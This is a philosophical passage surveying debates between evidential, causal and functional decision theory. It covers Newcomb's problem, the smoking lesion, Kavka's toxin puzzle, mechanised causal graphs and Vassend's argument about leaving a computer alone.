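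Schwarz takes the third objection from earlier work by Stern. Suppose the agent is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. On the first, there is a 90% chance that she intervenes to smoke and a 90% chance that she stays healthy. On the second, both chances are 10%. On each hypothesis, her intervention and her health are independent. But if she starts out thinking the hypotheses equally likely, intervening to smoke makes her 90% sure of the first one. Her probability of staying healthy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she intervenes to abstain, it is 0.18. Her intervention is evidence about her health without influencing it, just as one toss of the coin of unknown bias is evidence about the next.

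The usual repair is to calculate the value of each act under each hypothesis, then average the results using the probabilities she gave the hypotheses before she took her act into account. This works, but it is the ordinary formula for CDT, which weights states by P(K) rather than P(K | A). Schwarz concludes that the theory can then do without interventions. If so, the two sides disagree about a principle of choice after all, because they disagree about which weights to use.

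Stern proposes a different repair that keeps the evidential formula. He adds the condition that, just before a genuine choice, the objective chances do not favour any of the options. The agent is then equally likely to smoke under both hypotheses above, so smoking is no evidence for either, and her probability of staying healthy is 50% whatever she does.

The condition must also cover cases where the agent already knows an effect of her choice. In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous to the baby. If she smokes, the genetic condition is less likely to be the explanation. So smoking is good news even if it is an intervention, although it does not cure the genetic condition. Stern argues that a strong enough limit on the chances gives the causal verdict in cases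 like this too.

Stern admits that the condition may seem too strict, since genes or upbringing often already dispose people to choose one way before they decide. If the percentages in the population of 1,000 are chances, people with G have a 90% chance of acting and the others have a 10% chance, so none of them makes a genuine choice by his standard. He leaves open whether to accept the condition, but its consequences are severe for anyone who wants advice about how to act when an inherited cause has influenced her.

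### Whether deliberating frees an act from its history

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, defends the weaker claim that an act may have causes, but the agent shouldn't treat it as evidence of them while she is deciding. He draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". An observer can infer from a woman's smoking that she probably has a gene that promotes smoking. According to Price, she can't make the same inference while she deliberates, because she has the final say over whether she smokes.

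Price's argument resembles a familiar objection to time travel. Suppose an agent believes her act is correlated with some earlier fact. If she could learn that fact before deciding, she could choose the act that didn't match it and break the correlation. He concludes that a free agent can't regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle know beforehand.

He also has a test for which correlations to ignore. If people were assigned to the options at random and those assigned to refrain would do no better, the agent should disregard the correlation. People assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as people assigned to smoke, so the agent may smoke. In the population of 1,000, random assignment would give both groups a 50% chance of the million, so she should act. This holds in both versions of the example, because assigning someone an act doesn't change the rule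 that the predictor examines.

Newcomb's problem passes the test only if the predictor could foresee even a randomly assigned choice. In that case Price recommends taking one box. He denies the two-boxers' claim that a successful one-boxer would have had another $1,000 if she had taken both. On his view, what an act causes *is* what it gives a deliberating agent evidence for, so her choice causes the box to be full. With a more realistic predictor, who could not foresee random choices, he sides with the two-boxers.

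Price uses a bet on a fair coin to argue that evidence should have priority in such strange cases. A bet on heads wins $100, and a bet on tails wins $50. A reliable crystal ball shows that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when the agent bets. Given this information, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Given only the coin's chances, they are worth $50 and $25. David Lewis thought people with this kind of information should use it. But if the agent is also allowed not to bet, the information applies only on condition that she bets, and Lewis's version of CDT seems to imply that she should ignore it and choose heads. Price finds it implausible that being able to turn down free money should make this difference. Lewis had set such cases aside and said he had no firm views about them.

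The argument about breaking the correlation is less convincing when applied to G. A woman who learned from a test that she had G could refrain, but so do 50 of the 500 people with G in the table, and one more exception wouldn't refute a correlation of this strength. The correlation would disappear if everyone took the test and then did the opposite of what people with their result usually do, but that doesn't show that an agent who hasn't taken the test should ignore the correlation.

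The table also makes it hard to believe that deliberating by itself makes an act independent of its history. All 1,000 people may have deliberated, and each may have felt that the choice was entirely up to her. Yet people with G acted nine times as often as people without it. The rates would have been about equal if deliberating had made their acts independent of G. Someone about to make the same choice can't expect to be different just because she is deliberating too.

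Price can answer that these figures are meant for observers. But the agent becomes an observer of her own act as soon as she performs it. She can foresee that she will then have to think it 90% likely that she has G, unless something she noticed while deliberating had already revealed whether she has it, as Eells supposed it would. A causal theorist can accept this, because under CDT the agent weights the possibilities by the probabilities she had before she took her act into account, even though acting may be very bad news about G.

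### A decision made before the prediction

Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976 and had also held that agents should not assign probabilities to their own acts. He came to doubt the second view as a general principle because people can often predict their own acts, such as brushing their teeth tonight. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he applies the principle only to the choice an agent is currently making, and he adds a separate node to the causal diagram for the decision that causes the act.

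The extra node matters when the decision has effects of its own. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks his intention, and he gets the money whether or not he drinks. At noon he will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how he could sincerely intend to. Spohn thinks he should decide before midnight to drink, which includes refusing to reconsider, and then drink. His decision causes both the drinking and the payment.

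Spohn thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure. In his diagram, the agent's decision to take one box causes her to take it and also causes the predictor to expect it, so she should take one box even under CDT. Eells had drawn the diagram differently, with some earlier factor causing both the decision and the prediction. These are the two versions of the worked example, with the million depending on G in Eells's diagram and on what G influences in Spohn's.

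Spohn treats medical cases the same way. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises smoking. If the desire to smoke caused cancer other than through smoking, he thinks a rational person would not have the desire and so would not smoke. This is good advice for someone whose desires can still change before the harm is done, but a person who already has the desire and has already suffered the harm would gain nothing by giving up cigarettes.

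Newcomb's problem raises the same question of timing, because the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which many people hold without having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal's objection that people sometimes change their minds completely applies here. If the agent can still reach either conclusion after the predictor has filled the boxes, her current decision isn't the one that influenced the prediction.

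### Giving the rule its own place in the diagram

MacDermott and colleagues use a notation that makes explicit the choice of where to cut the chain of causes. In their *mechanised* causal graphs, every ordinary variable has a second node that fixes how it responds to its causes. If D is the agent's decision, its second node, D̃, is her decision rule, by which they mean her whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, D̃ influences both her decision and the prediction, so the graph doesn't need a separate "predisposition".

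If U is her utility, E[ ] stands for an expected value and "do" marks an intervention, the three theories become:

EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

A follower of CDT removes the arrow that runs from the rule to the decision, while a follower of EDT leaves it in place. A follower of FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects her utility through both the prediction and her decision.

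The third formula also leaves out her observations, which matters when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do if she saw that the large box was full. Followers of EDT and CDT would take both boxes, so they usually find the large one empty and get $11,000 on average. An agent who follows the rule "take only the large box if it is full, and both if it is empty" gets $990,010 on average. A follower of EDT or CDT would bind herself to this rule in advance if she could. A follower of FDT obeys it without having bound herself, even when she can see the million.

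MacDermott and colleagues separate this feature from FDT's view of what the rule is. They describe an "updateless" version of CDT that also chooses a rule without taking observations into account, but counts only ordinary physical effects:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
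| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causal theorist who moves the cut back to the rule will therefore take one box. But she will cooperate with a copy only if she also treats her rule and the copy's as a single rule, so that setting one sets the other.

The theories also need different kinds of evidence. EDT needs only records of how similar agents chose and what they got. CDT needs something like a trial that assigns *acts* at random, and the updateless version needs one that assigns *rules* at random. In the worked example, a trial of rules could show whether the million depended on G or on the rule, which the survey couldn't. If it depended on G, half of each group would get the million, and if it depended on the rule, 90% of one group and 10% of the other would. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows, even in principle,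 what experiment would provide the evidence FDT needs. People can often imagine a piece of source code compiling differently everywhere at once, but the idea isn't precise enough to show how to learn the effects of such a change from experiments. That would take something like a formal theory of logical causes.

They suggest replacing FDT with an updateless version of EDT, which avoids this difficulty by conditioning on the rule. They think the two theories give different advice only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. The first version of the worked example is one of these problems, since conditioning on the rule makes refraining worth $900,000, while intervening on it makes acting better by $1,000. If Neal is right that a lesion could affect people's rules, replacing FDT would change what those people should do.

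### Choices that cut nothing

Followers of EDT often reach causal verdicts by conditioning on whatever links the act to the outcome, as Eells did with the craving. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that this can't replace causal reasoning. His example is a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, so she should leave it alone. Vassend thinks she reasons from two claims:

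1. Leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
2. Meddling with it will lower that probability.

Suppose that a computer has two equally common kinds of internal conditions, and that a component adjusts itself to match them 90% of the time. The computer works when they match. If the owner forces the component into either position, it will match only half the time. CDT gives the correct probability that the computer works in both cases. Under CDT, forcing the component cuts the link between it and the conditions, so the probability drops from 90% to 50%. Leaving it alone cuts nothing, so the probability stays at 90%.

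Under EDT, the natural reading of "won't change the probability" is that the probability given the act equals the overall probability. But the overall probability is an average over everything she might do. If she thinks she is equally likely to leave the component alone, force it one way or force it the other, the average is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 63%, so leaving the computer alone *raises* the probability that it works. Vassend offers a general proof that the two claims conflict under EDT. Conditioning on some further factor doesn't help, because here no common cause links her choice to the computer's behaviour. The proof has an exception he doesn't mention, since the average is 90% and both claims hold if she is already certain that she will leave the computer alone, but an owner who is still deciding isn't certain of that.

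EDT still recommends the right choice, since 90% is more than 50%. Vassend objects to how she gets those figures. In the past, the computer worked 90% of the time with the component in either position, so a record of positions and results would make forcing the component look harmless. She needs one set of probabilities for the undisturbed computer and another for when she forces the component, and he thinks the difference between them is causal. If evidential theorists may use whatever conditional probabilities they like, they could also stipulate that smoking is no evidence of cancer in the lesion case, leaving nothing to dispute. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, maintains that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Vassend accepts that one can write them that way, but he doesn't accept that this explains where they come from.

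He adds that the owner can't take her overall probability from experience. If the computer has malfunctioned about one week in three, she would like to give it a two-thirds chance of getting through next week. But under EDT, her overall probability must be lower if she might meddle with it. An evidential theorist has a good answer. The record comes from weeks in which she left the computer alone, so it gives her the probability *on condition* that she does so again. She could learn the probability on condition that she meddles by watching what happens to people who meddle with their computers, without any theory of how the parts affect each other. She would still have to judge whether those people knew as little about repairs as she does.
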